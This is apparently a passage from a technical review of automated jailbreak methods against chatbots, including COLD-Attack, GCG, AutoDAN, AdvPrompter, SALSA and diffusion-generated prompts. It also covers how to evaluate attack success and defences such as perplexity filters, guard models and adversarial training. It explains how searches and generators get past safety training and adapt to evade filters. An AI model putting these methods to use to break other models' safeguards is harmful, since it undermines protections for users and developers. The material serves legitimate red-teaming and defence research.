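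COLD-Attack's success rate depends partly on how Guo, Yu and colleagues chose its final prompts. COLD-Attack produced eight prompts for each request, and GPT-4 picked the one whose reply looked most like a success. GPT-4 also judged the result. If each prompt had an independent 13% chance of working, and GPT-4 always picked a working one when there was one, the final success rate would be about 67%. COLD-Attack's true rate per prompt could therefore be well below 66%, though this calculation doesn't estimate it, because requests differ in difficulty. AutoDAN also had eight tries per request, while GCG had one.

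GCG was at another disadvantage, because it stopped as soon as a reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. On Mistral, every attack met that condition, but GPT-4 rated only 42% of them successful. GCG might have done better if it had kept searching. The main experiment also left out the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot, so the success rates may not apply to a chatbot that has one.

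GBDA and PEZ did worse than no attack on some models. On Vicuna, GPT-4 judged 30% of the plain requests successful, but only 8% with GBDA's text added and 6% with PEZ's. The added text seems mainly to have confused the model. GBDA had worked well on classifiers, probably because in that setting it starts from a real sentence and needs to change only a few tokens, so discretisation does little damage. An attack on a chatbot has to create every added token, and discretisation can degrade each one.

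COLD-Attack's prompts were also more varied than AutoDAN's. On a measure of similarity among the prompts in a set, where 1 means nearly identical, COLD-Attack scored between 0.29 and 0.48, while AutoDAN scored 1.00 on every model. When transferred to GPT-3.5, COLD-Attack's prompts found on Llama 2 succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 12% for AutoDAN's, but its prompts found on Vicuna succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with 34% for AutoDAN's.

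### Sampling or noisy optimisation

In theory, Langevin dynamics samples soft sequences with probability proportional to e^(−energy). This requires noise matched to the step size, very small steps and a very long run, but COLD runs for a couple of thousand steps and reduces the noise as it goes.

Reducing the noise changes the distribution the program samples from. For a fixed step size, the noise sets a temperature T, and the sampler visits each soft sequence with a probability proportional to e^(−energy/T). Suppose two equally wide valleys have energies of 1 and 1.5. The sampler favors the deeper valley by 1.6 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and by almost 150 to 1 at a temperature of 0.1. Qin and colleagues typically reduce the noise to a hundredth of its starting level without changing the step size, and describe this as moving from exploration to optimization.

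A short run may not reach the deeper valley and can instead settle in whichever valley it occupies when the noise becomes too weak to push it out. Different runs then produce different texts, which explains how COLD-Attack can find varied prompts even though it ends as an optimiser. But as with the Metropolis–Hastings attack, a tester can't infer from these prompts which kinds of failure are common.

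Even an endless run at the right temperature would sample soft sequences rather than texts. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* demonstrates this with a toy language of two tokens, whose embeddings are −1 and +1. The language is small enough to calculate the correct probability of every text, and COLD's distribution was far from correct. This version of COLD allowed any number as an embedding, whereas the real method uses weighted averages of token embeddings, but the paper argues that the objection applies to both.

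MuCoLa came close to the correct distribution at some step sizes but never matched it. It uses only the slope of the energy function at each real token, and the slopes at the two tokens, −1 and +1, don't determine which has the lower energy. Two energy functions could have the same slopes at both tokens but quite different correct distributions, and MuCoLa would sample the same way for both.

The paper's own samplers use the gradient to propose real tokens, then accept or reject each proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. In one experiment, GPT-2 had to write short restaurant reviews about a given type of food, with 140 reviews per method.

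| Method | Right type of food | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 12% | 5.1 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 |
| Best corrected sampler | 99% | 5.2 |

The comparison didn't include COLD or any adversarial prompts, so the benefit for robustness testing is uncertain. COLD-Attack is best understood as a noisy optimiser that runs several times and keeps the best result.

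### Later work on continuous relaxations

Projected gradient descent, a standard way to attack image classifiers, takes a gradient step and then moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) applies it to chatbots. Each position in the adversarial text holds a weight for every token, with weights that must be at least 0 and add up to 1.

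Suppose a gradient step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Projecting these onto the nearest permitted weights gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so the third token drops out. Softmax, by contrast, always gives every token some weight. In one example, these projections reduced the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10.

Another projection limits how evenly a position can spread its weight. In the two-token example, the most even mixture allowed might be 90% and 10%. The lowest possible error is then 0.64 instead of 0, much closer to the error of a real token. The program also discretises the text after every step, measures the loss on real tokens and keeps the best text so far. COLD-Attack discretises only once, at the end, so it doesn't check during the search whether the soft sequence will still work as real tokens.

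In tests by Geisler and colleagues on Vicuna-7B, with 60 seconds per prompt, projected gradient descent succeeded 87% of the time, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%. They counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as a success. They ran 25 searches in parallel and divided the time among them, so a single search would have taken longer than 60 seconds. They had tuned projected gradient descent on the same model, using 50 of the prompts. GBDA's 40% may not reflect any real effect, because a later version of Vicuna gave no refusal phrase for 48% of plain requests in the COLD-Attack experiments.

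Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. Allowing the length to vary and limiting the spread of the weights lowered the average loss from 0.092 to 0.078, but the standard errors were about 0.01, so these additions may have made little difference. Even with them, the search sometimes took many steps to find a better text, and good prompts were much harder to find in real tokens than in soft text. The experiments measured speed and success but not readability, so they don't show whether this relaxation could replace COLD's for fluent prompts.

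Other researchers have kept working with embeddings. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) optimises them by gradient descent, with a regularisation term (an extra penalty) in the loss, and then converts them to tokens.

These methods have been tested on different models, requests and time limits, so it is hard to tell which relaxation works best. *Claudini* (2026) compares more than 30 white-box attacks, giving each the same amount of computation and number of added tokens. It ranks them by their loss on the target response, which doesn't measure readability, COLD-Attack's main advantage. It then has an AI agent design new attack algorithms based on the existing ones, and compares the agent's results with those of a standard program that only tunes the existing methods' settings.

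## Training a generator instead of searching for each prompt

A search such as COLD-Attack starts afresh for every request. Amortisation replaces these repeated searches with training a model that then writes adversarial prompts through ordinary sampling. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator for about 16 hours against each victim model with 7 billion parameters, after which it wrote a prompt in one or two seconds. A separate search with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) or AutoDAN (the token-by-token attack) took just over 20 minutes per prompt. On equal hardware, training would save time only after about 45 prompts, so a tester with five requests would do better to search.

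The generator should learn the distribution defined by the shared formula. A perfectly trained generator would produce each prompt with probability proportional to its score from the first sample, whereas a Metropolis–Hastings walk approaches these probabilities slowly. Real generators only approximate this distribution. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also requires some training in advance, to learn its twist function.

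### Searching or sampling a latent space

An autoencoder learns to compress a text into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and to decode that vector back into text. A program can change the vector slightly and decode the result, so it doesn't have to repair a soft sequence afterwards.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) searched for triggers, short phrases that make a classifier fail when placed in front of almost any input. To produce fluent triggers, they used an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, with a component that turns random noise into latent vectors. The search used the gradient of the classifier's loss to adjust the noise, but kept it near its starting point because unusual vectors decode into poor text.

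Eight-word triggers cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 82.6% to 8.6% on negative reviews and from 89.0% to 27.0% on positive ones. An earlier attack that searched over words directly cut accuracy further, to 2.9% on negative reviews and 15.5% on positive ones, but its triggers were gibberish. When raters compared triggers from the two methods, 78% of their judgements favored the new method's as more natural and 11% favored the earlier method's. The phrase "combined energy efficiency" alone reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 20%.

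The results on sentence pairs are harder to interpret. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 3% on pairs where the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. But the trigger made the second sentence begin by describing a drowning man. That would contradict many of the first sentences, so some of the classifier's new answers were probably right.

Song and colleagues still ran a search to find each trigger. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) instead trains a variational autoencoder on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found against three small open models. The autoencoder's latent vectors follow a known random distribution, so the program can attack a new model without a search. It draws random vectors, decodes each into a suffix and appends it to the request.

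With 100 suffixes per request, at least one worked for 96% of requests on Llama-2-13b-chat and for every request on Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b. On Llama 2, a single suffix worked 5% of the time. The table compares the reported rates with those expected if each attempt independently had a 5% chance of working.

| Suffixes tried | Reported success | Independent 5% chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
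| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The high success rate on Llama 2 therefore comes mostly from trying many weak suffixes. This also explains much of SALSA's lead over GCG, which succeeded on 22% of the same requests without having 100 samples to try.

In a control experiment on GPT-4o, 100 suffixes drawn from the training set succeeded on 32% of requests, compared with 45% for newly generated ones. Each test used 100 requests, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (24% to 42% and 36% to 55%). The autoencoder probably adds something, but reusing old suffixes achieves most of the effect.

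Generating the suffixes took 0.04 seconds per request, not counting the original GCG searches, the training or the 100 replies the victim model has to generate. Rajput and Subramanyam report no perplexities, but their published suffixes are gibberish like GCG's, so a perplexity filter would probably catch them.

### Training a language model on search results

A language model can also learn from successful attacks and adapt each suffix to the request. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes AmpleGCG as a generator trained on candidates collected throughout GCG's runs, because many suffixes with a fairly high loss also work. A scoring model removed the candidates that failed. The trained generator quickly finds many successful suffixes, but they are gibberish like its training data.

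AdvPrompter generates its own training data. In each round, it proposes next tokens, and a beam search keeps the partial suffixes that make the target response likely and are fluent, as measured by their probability under an ordinary language model. Fine-tuning AdvPrompter on the resulting suffixes improves its proposals for the next round. This resembles BEAST with a proposal model that improves between rounds. Training requires the victim's token probabilities but not its gradients.

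The table shows success on requests not used in training, measured by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases. GCG and AutoDAN each had to find a single suffix that would work across requests. The "warm start" version of AdvPrompter first trained on suffixes that a search had found against Vicuna-13b.

| Victim | Method | One try | Ten tries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | AdvPrompter | 33.4% | 87.5% | 12 |
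| Vicuna-7b | AutoDAN | 63.2% | 84.9% | 76 |
| Vicuna-7b | GCG | 36.7% | 82.7% | 91,473 |
| Llama-2-7b | AdvPrompter | 1.0% | 7.7% | 87 |
| Llama-2-7b | AdvPrompter, warm start | 12.5% | 46.1% | 159 |
| Llama-2-7b | AutoDAN | 1.0% | 2.1% | 374 |
| Llama-2-7b | GCG | 1.0% | 2.1% | 106,375 |

AdvPrompter's advantage is that it can make ten tries with almost no computation. With one try on Vicuna, AutoDAN did much better than AdvPrompter. GCG did better still when it searched separately for each request, succeeding on 99.1% of the training requests with one suffix each, compared with 56.7% for AdvPrompter.

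*GASP* (2024) objects that AdvPrompter's inner search still operates on individual tokens. Its own method searches a latent space, using feedback from the victim model, and then fine-tunes a language model on the suffixes it finds.

### Learning from rewards without collapsing

A generator can also learn directly from a reward for each prompt it writes, but ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-reward prompts. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward.

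Their reward R(x) is the shared formula with an adjustable weight on each factor. One factor is the prompt's probability under an ordinary language model. The other comes from a classifier that scores several of the victim's replies for toxicity. For each prompt x, training reduces

loss(x) = ( log( Z × q(x) / R(x) ) )²

where q(x) is the generator's probability of writing x, and Z is a learned estimate of the sum of all rewards. Earlier methods went to some trouble to avoid computing that sum.

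With a weight of 1, the three railway prompts have rewards of 0.014, 0.050 and 0.045, so Z should be their sum, 0.109. An untrained generator writes the plain timetable question 70% of the time, which makes Z × q(x) about five times that prompt's reward and gives a loss of 2.9. It writes the request for rhyming couplets 5% of the time, which makes Z × q(x) about an eighth of that prompt's reward and gives a loss of 4.5. Training lowers the first probability and raises the second until the three probabilities reach 13%, 46% and 41%, where all three losses are zero.

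The weights were hard to set. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that all scored well for toxicity but had log-probabilities of −83, −88 and −26. The first two therefore got far lower rewards, partly because they were longer. To make the method less sensitive to the weights, they added a second stage. They collected every prompt from the first stage that passed a threshold on both factors, then trained a fresh copy of the original generator on all of them equally.

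The next table gives the share of 1,024 generated prompts that got a toxic reply. Each generator had trained against the small chatbot Gemma-2b-it. These generators choose their own subjects, so the rates aren't comparable with AdvPrompter's.

| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Ten other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0% | 0% on all |
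| GFlowNet, first stage | 12% | 4% to 44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 23% to 77% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on Gemma, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time, which would have made it nearly useless to a developer. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the novelty bonus produced more varied prompts than the GFlowNet method (an average cosine distance of 0.85 compared with 0.68), but none of them worked, while 63% of the GFlowNet method's did.

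Training against Llama 2 took about 42 hours for the first stage and 2 hours for the second, compared with more than five days for REINFORCE. The main comparison doesn't include perplexity, and it uses the same classifier for the reward and for judging success, which may inflate the success rates.

### Filling in the prompt with a diffusion model

A masked diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides of each blank, so it can take a fixed reply and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) uses this to generate adversarial prompts without a search, extra training or any access to the victim model.

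The method works because the model has learned the joint probability of prompts and replies. If y is the fixed reply, then

p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)

This is the shared formula with a weight of 1 and the reply as the wanted property. However, both probabilities come from the diffusion model, so the prompts work only if the victim model would respond similarly. Lüdke and colleagues argue that it often would, because language models learn from overlapping data. If each prompt has a chance α of working, the chance that at least one of N independent prompts works is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. If α is one in a thousand, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 prompts works.

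The experiments tested 100 harmful requests on six open models, including three versions of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training. In the table, every method except GCG, which searched against each victim model directly, had 2,000 prompts per request. An attack on a request counted as a success if it produced at least one harmful reply.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
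|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Random typographical changes | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrases from an uncensored model | – | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| GCG | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1% |

The paraphrases are the most useful comparison because they are also natural text and were tested with as many tries. Their results show that rewording accounts for only part of the diffusion model's success. The success rate also depends on the judge, and on MixAT it fell from 88% to 45% with a different one. Against GPT-5, with 100 prompts per request, the diffusion model succeeded on 53% of requests, compared with 13% for random typographical changes.

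The prompts had about the same perplexity as ordinary user prompts and were more varied than those from any other method tested. They don't have to contain the original request, though, and some published examples ask for something rather different.

The compute comparison favors the diffusion model because it leaves out the victim model's replies. A full test uses 2,000 prompts for each of 100 requests, so the victim has to generate 200,000 replies and a judge has to evaluate them. The comparison also leaves out the diffusion model's pretraining on 20 trillion tokens, which someone else had already done. A model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens did nearly as well, but one trained on 0.58 trillion succeeded on only 5% of requests against MixAT. The last model began as a left-to-right model, which may also have hurt its performance. Diffusion models fine-tuned to follow instructions were poor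 at the task, so Lüdke and colleagues suggest that developers release only those versions.

### Where search is still necessary

The diffusion results are the best evidence that a tester doesn't need search. Lüdke and colleagues found that guiding each round with the victim model's probabilities worked only as well as using the same compute to generate more unguided prompts. But the unguided method already succeeded on nearly every request, so guidance could not have helped much.

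Feedback from the victim helps when the number of tries is smaller. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion generator further on a judge's scores. It beat the version without this extra training, given the same number of replies from the victim.

The other generators depend on search more directly. SALSA and AmpleGCG are trained on GCG's results, and AdvPrompter runs a beam search throughout its training. On Llama 2, AdvPrompter's search rarely found anything to train on. Starting with suffixes from an earlier search raised its success rate with ten tries from 7.7% to 46.1%.

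A generator is also limited by its training data. About three quarters of SALSA's training suffixes came from attacks on a single model, and Rajput and Subramanyam expect to have to collect new ones as safety training changes. The diffusion model is trained on what usually comes before a reply, but it has no information about a particular victim. Given a poem about the 9:15 to York, it would probably suggest "Write a poem about the 9:15 to York", which the railway assistant is instructed to refuse. If including the word "timetable" made the assistant more likely to comply, only a method that tried prompts on the assistant would be likely to discover this.

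Generators and searches also work well together. When Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to suggest candidate tokens for AutoDAN, the search ran about ten times faster with similar or better success. A tester could also sample from a generator first and run the slower search only on requests where every sample fails.

### Using the samples for safety training

A developer needs thousands of adversarial prompts to train a chatbot against them, so a generator that takes little compute per prompt is useful even when each prompt is weak. Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots to refuse 2,000 of AdvPrompter's prompts. With six tries per request, AdvPrompter's success rate fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna-7b and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral-7b, while the chatbots' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. When they trained AdvPrompter again on the fine-tuned chatbots, its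 success rate recovered to about a third of the original, so the first figures overstate the protection against an attacker who adapts.

The variety of the generated prompts also matters. Lee and colleagues trained separate copies of Gemma-2b-it, each to refuse prompts from one of their methods. The copy trained on prompts from the two-stage GFlowNet method also resisted prompts from the other reinforcement-learning methods, but none of the other copies resisted the GFlowNet prompts.

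*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) did the same with diffusion-generated prompts on Llama-3-8B. Training on these prompts alone cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 98% to 23%, but random typographical changes still worked on 88% of requests. When training also included small worst-case changes to the chatbot's input embeddings, the share of requests on which any of five attacks succeeded fell to 36%, compared with 77% for the next best defence. This comparison favours Hu and colleagues' method, because the 77% came entirely from the diffusion attack, which they had trained against.

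Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts per request and tried them on the chatbot before training it. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts per request stopped the diffusion attack on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. The defence also made the chatbot less helpful. Its score on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 0.66 to 0.46, about the same as with other forms of adversarial training.

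## How to judge the reported results

AutoDAN, the token-by-token attack, has a reported success rate of 92% against Llama-2-7B in one paper and 2% in another. Both numbers could be correct, because a success rate also depends on who judged the replies, how often the target model complied without any attack, how much computation and access each method had, and which model and settings the researchers chose.

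### Who decided that an attack worked

Phrase matching takes fewer resources than any other way to judge an attack. It counts any reply without a known refusal phrase as a success, so it wrongly includes refusals that use other wording and replies that change the subject.

Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 replies to AutoDAN's prompts by hand, counting a reply as a success only if it engaged with the request, stayed on topic and contained harmful content. In 48 cases the two labellers disagreed or at least one was unsure, for example because the reply was too vague to be useful. The table extends the earlier comparison of human labels and phrase matching to three other automatic judges, and gives the share of replies that each counted as successes.

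| Judge | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 85.8% | 56.8% | 10.5% |
| No refusal phrase | 97.0% | 73.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4, detailed instructions | 87.0% | 58.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4, one-line question | 80.5% | 45.5% | 1.0% |
| Small classifier for harmful text | 5.5% | 10.0% | 0.5% |

Phrase matching overstated success by 11 to 16 percentage points compared with the human labels. (The paper's text gives 9 to 15, which is the gap between phrase matching and the better GPT-4 judge.) GPT-4 came close to the human totals when given detailed instructions and an example, but not when given only a one-line question. A success rate judged by GPT-4 therefore means little unless the paper also gives the instructions.

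A judge can get the total right and still be wrong about individual replies. On GPT-4's replies, the better judge's total was only 4 points too high, but its F1 score, which combines the share of counted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the judge counted, was 53%. Its accuracy was 88.5%, but so few replies were real successes that labeling every reply a failure would have been about as accurate.

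Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies from four open chatbots, without knowing which attack or model had produced each one, and used the labels to measure the errors of six automatic judges. The last two columns of the next table show the result of applying four judges' error rates to two hypothetical attacks with true success rates of 90% and 2%.

| Judge | Failures passed | Successes missed | Reported if truly 90% | Reported if truly 2% |
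|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, new instructions | 10% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained for the HarmBench benchmark | 4% | 18% | 74% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 3% | 42% | 53% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 8% | 52% | 44% | 9% |

The strong attack could score anywhere from 44% to 86%, and most of the weak attack's reported successes would be false. A judge's real error rate varies with the replies, since a plain refusal is easy to recognise. Some attacks scored 0% with the HarmBench judge, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly passed 4% of every set of failed replies.

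Judging errors also accumulate when an attack gets several tries. If a judge wrongly marks 4% of failed replies as successes, and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one of eight failures as a success 28% of the time, and at least one of 100 failures 98% of the time. When a method tries hundreds of prompts per request, someone should therefore read the replies marked as successes.

A reply can also be harmful in tone but useless in content. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Nikolić and colleagues that jailbreaks can cut a model's accuracy on mathematical reasoning tasks by up to 92%. A judge that checks only whether a reply is harmful would miss this loss of accuracy.

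### What the victim does without an attack

In Guo and colleagues' COLD-Attack experiments, 48% of Vicuna-7B's replies to plain requests contained no refusal phrase, so an attack with a 50% success rate by the same measure would have raised that figure by only two percentage points.

A baseline from one paper can't replace one missing from another, because baselines can change a lot between experiments on the same model. Zhu and colleagues tested the same version of Vicuna as Guo and colleagues, with requests from the same collection, and only 4% passed their phrase check. Guo and colleagues left out the system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two groups also used different requests and phrase lists.

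The choice of judge can even change whether an attack seems to help. Universal adversarial triggers, a 2019 attack that uses gradients to swap tokens, raised the share of Vicuna's replies without a refusal phrase from 48% to 58%. On the same requests, the share of replies that GPT-4 judged successful fell from 30% to 10%. The added text probably confused the model, as the text added by GBDA and PEZ did.

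The baseline should also get as many tries as the attack. If a chatbot had an independent 30% chance of complying with a plain request each time, at least one of eight tries would succeed 94% of the time. The real figure would be lower because replies to the same request aren't independent, but comparing one plain try with the best of eight attacks still exaggerates the attack's effect.

### Comparing attacks on a common budget

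The independent test of BEAST was part of a comparison in which Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks against ten models on the same 300 requests. They measured computation in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

Their filter against rare token pairs uses the frequencies of pairs in a trillion tokens of text. It looks at eight tokens at a time, which contain seven pairs, and computes

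perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

where each p is the probability of a token given the one before it. Suppose that an ordinary pair has a probability of one in 100 and a very rare pair one in a billion. (These numbers are invented.) Eight tokens with one very rare pair then have a perplexity of 1,000, with two 10,000, and with three 100,000. The filter's threshold was about 38,000, so it would allow two such pairs but not three. About 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

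The table gives average success rates over the ten models. PAIR is an attack in which one chatbot repeatedly rewrites a request. The random search changes tokens inside a human-written prompt template.

| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template | 89% | 82% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (the genetic method) | 22% | 19% |
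| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The last three attacks aim for fluent text from the start. On average they did worse than the first two, even with a filter that should favor them. But GCG's lead over the genetic method was small, and the genetic method did better on four of the ten models.

The budgets weren't perfectly equal, because each attack had its own rule for when to stop. A count of arithmetic operations also leaves out the human effort that went into the random search's template. The comparison didn't include COLD-Attack or the token-by-token AutoDAN, so it doesn't show whether GCG would beat them under the same conditions.

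A limited computing budget can also make a defence look stronger than it is. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the random search succeeded 62% of the time against both the token-pair filter and a filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity, but the second filter took about 4.5 times as much computation to beat. A tester who stopped at the amount needed for the first filter might have concluded that the second was safer.

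Stricter filters stop more attacks but also wrongly flag more ordinary text. With a threshold that flags one ordinary text in 20 instead of one in 1,000, the random search rarely succeeded more than 25% of the time on Llama-2-7B. Even the lenient threshold rejected 29% of the test requests when they were translated into German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English, because the text used to build the filter was mostly English.

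When comparing attacks, equal access to the target model matters as much as equal computation. GCG needs the model's gradients, while PAIR needs only its replies, so a result showing that GCG beats PAIR does little to help a tester who can't see the model's weights choose between them.

### Which models the results describe

AutoDAN, BEAST and COLD-Attack report their headline results mainly on open models from 2023, such as Vicuna, Guanaco, Mistral and Llama 2. Those rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on a current chatbot, and a newer model isn't necessarily harder to attack. In the common-budget comparison, the adapted GCG succeeded 24% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 7% on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The adapted random search rose from 63% to 96%, so testing either attack alone would have been misleading about the other.

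Models also differ in how well starting with the target response predicts what they do next. With a system prompt that emphasised safety, Gemma-7B often began with the target response and then immediately refused.

Results for models from 2025 are mixed. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used an attack designed to transfer to find suffixes on three open models, then tried them on closed ones. Success ranged from 1% to 22% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 3% to 11% on GPT-4.1 Mini, depending on which open model was used in the search. The attacks had no access to the closed models during the search, so these rates are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could do. The diffusion method reached 53% on GPT-5 with 100 prompts per request, which suggests that many tries can still find failures in a more recent model.

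A tester can't judge a current product from published rates alone, because companies change their chatbots and filters without changing the product's name. Even a recent result may describe a system that no longer exists.

### Why papers disagree about AutoDAN and Llama 2

These checks explain much of the disagreement about AutoDAN. The table compares five results for the token-by-token attack on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A dash means the paper used the other measure.

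| Source | Setting | No refusal phrase | Judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Usual weight, tested on new requests | – | 11% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Heavier weight on attack success | – | 35% |
| Guo and colleagues | Best of eight suffixes, no system prompt | 92% | 68% |
| Guo and colleagues | With a system prompt | 76% | 18% |
| Paulus and colleagues | One suffix for many requests, ten tries | 2% | – |

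Zhu and colleagues fitted each suffix to one request and tested it on 25 others. A suffix worked on its own request 9% of the time with the usual weight and 31% with the heavier one. If eight independent suffixes each had those chances, at least one would work 53% or 95% of the time. Guo and colleagues report 68%, which lies between the two, so a single AutoDAN suffix may be about equally strong in both papers. This check is rough because attempts on the same request aren't independent.

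Adding a system prompt cut the judged success rate from 68% to 18%, but the rate measured by phrase matching fell only from 92% to 76%. A reader who saw only the phrase-matching results would miss most of the system prompt's effect. Guo and colleagues noticed that both attacks named AutoDAN often led to off-topic replies, which contain no refusal phrase but don't answer the request.

Finding one suffix that works for many requests is harder, which helps explain the 2%. Boreiko and colleagues' table also lists "AutoDan" at 1% on Llama 2, but that is the genetic method, whose results vary just as widely. Guo and colleagues report a judged success rate of 66% for the genetic method without a system prompt and 32% with one.

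### Low perplexity and readability

Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas also proposed perplexity filters in 2023. Jain and colleagues doubted that gradient methods could be both fluent and effective after their own attempt with GCG failed, but AutoDAN and COLD-Attack later achieved both on several open models. Most of COLD-Attack's prompts had perplexities below 60, while some of the plain test requests exceeded 100, so a filter strict enough to stop the attack would also have blocked requests with no adversarial text. The common-budget comparison later weakened the original argument further, because even GCG adapted fairly well to a filter.

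Zhang and colleagues, who developed the beam-search method Adversarial Decoding, argue that low perplexity doesn't make text readable, because each word can be easy to predict from the ones before it while the passage as a whole makes no sense. They asked GPT-4o to rate the readability of texts from 0 to 5 and compared this method with a perplexity filter.

In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues set a perplexity filter and a readability judge to each catch 80% of BEAST's jailbreak prompts. At that setting, the filter wrongly flagged 99% of ordinary prompts, while the judge wrongly flagged 5%.

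Most of the judge's alarms would still be false where attacks are rare. If ten attacks arrived among those 10,000 ordinary prompts, the judge would catch eight and raise 500 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms would be wrong. A provider could reasonably use such an alarm to trigger a closer check, but not to block a user.

The GPT-4o judge did worse on prompts that Adversarial Decoding had optimised for readability. To catch 80% of these, it had to flag 25% of ordinary prompts. The search had used Llama 3.1 8B, not GPT-4o, to rate readability, so text that scores well on readability with one model tends to score well with another.

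The perplexity filter did better than the readability judge on documents planted in a search archive. When each was set to catch 80% of the readability-optimised documents, the filter also flagged 17% of ordinary documents, while the judge flagged 63%. Which detector works better therefore depends on the kind of text and on what the attacker optimised.

The published version uses fixed thresholds instead. The readability judge rejected texts scoring below 2, and 97% of ordinary web documents passed. It flagged 45% of BEAST's jailbreak prompts and 15% of the readability-optimised ones, while the perplexity filter flagged none of either. The judge's detection rates are lower than the earlier 80% partly because the threshold no longer adjusts to the attack. All the jailbreak figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests a test of about 20 prompts. If so, the 45% figure represents 9 detections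 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%.

### Testing a defence against attacks that adapt

A filter may block attacks designed without it in mind but fail against one designed to get past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences using large computing budgets and attacks adapted to each defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

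Nasr and colleagues criticise two common ways of testing defences. Some researchers test a defence on a fixed collection of old attack prompts, which shows only that it stops those prompts. Others run a general search such as GCG without adapting it to the defence, and stop early. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario tested, including those where the fixed attacks never worked.

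They also consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. A tester who runs COLD-Attack once and finds no adversarial prompts therefore has only weak evidence that a chatbot is robust.

Newer defences need the same scrutiny. Du and colleagues compared several of them on 100 requests, using five attacks against each of three open chatbots. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. A perplexity filter reduced the average to 36%. It cut GCG's success on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9%, but didn't affect the genetic AutoDAN on any of the three models.

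Guard models are separate language models that check prompts or replies for harmful content. The best ones brought the average down to between 0% and 1%, but they took roughly 2 to 12 seconds per request and needed 16 to 29 gigabytes of memory. The attacks weren't designed to get past these guards, and an attacker can add a guard's verdict to the scores that guide a search. Zhang and colleagues found that optimising for this verdict alone could produce text that passed the guard but no longer worked on the chatbot, so a test has to measure whether the same text does both.

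Du and colleagues' defence, TrapSuffix, changes the chatbot instead of adding a guard. They choose a set of rare tokens as traps and fine-tune a small number of extra weights. The fine-tuning makes suffixes with trap tokens score well in an automated search, but steers the chatbot towards harmless replies to them. A search should then either get stuck or end with a suffix that contains a trap token, which the provider can recognise. The method needs only about 16 megabytes of extra memory.

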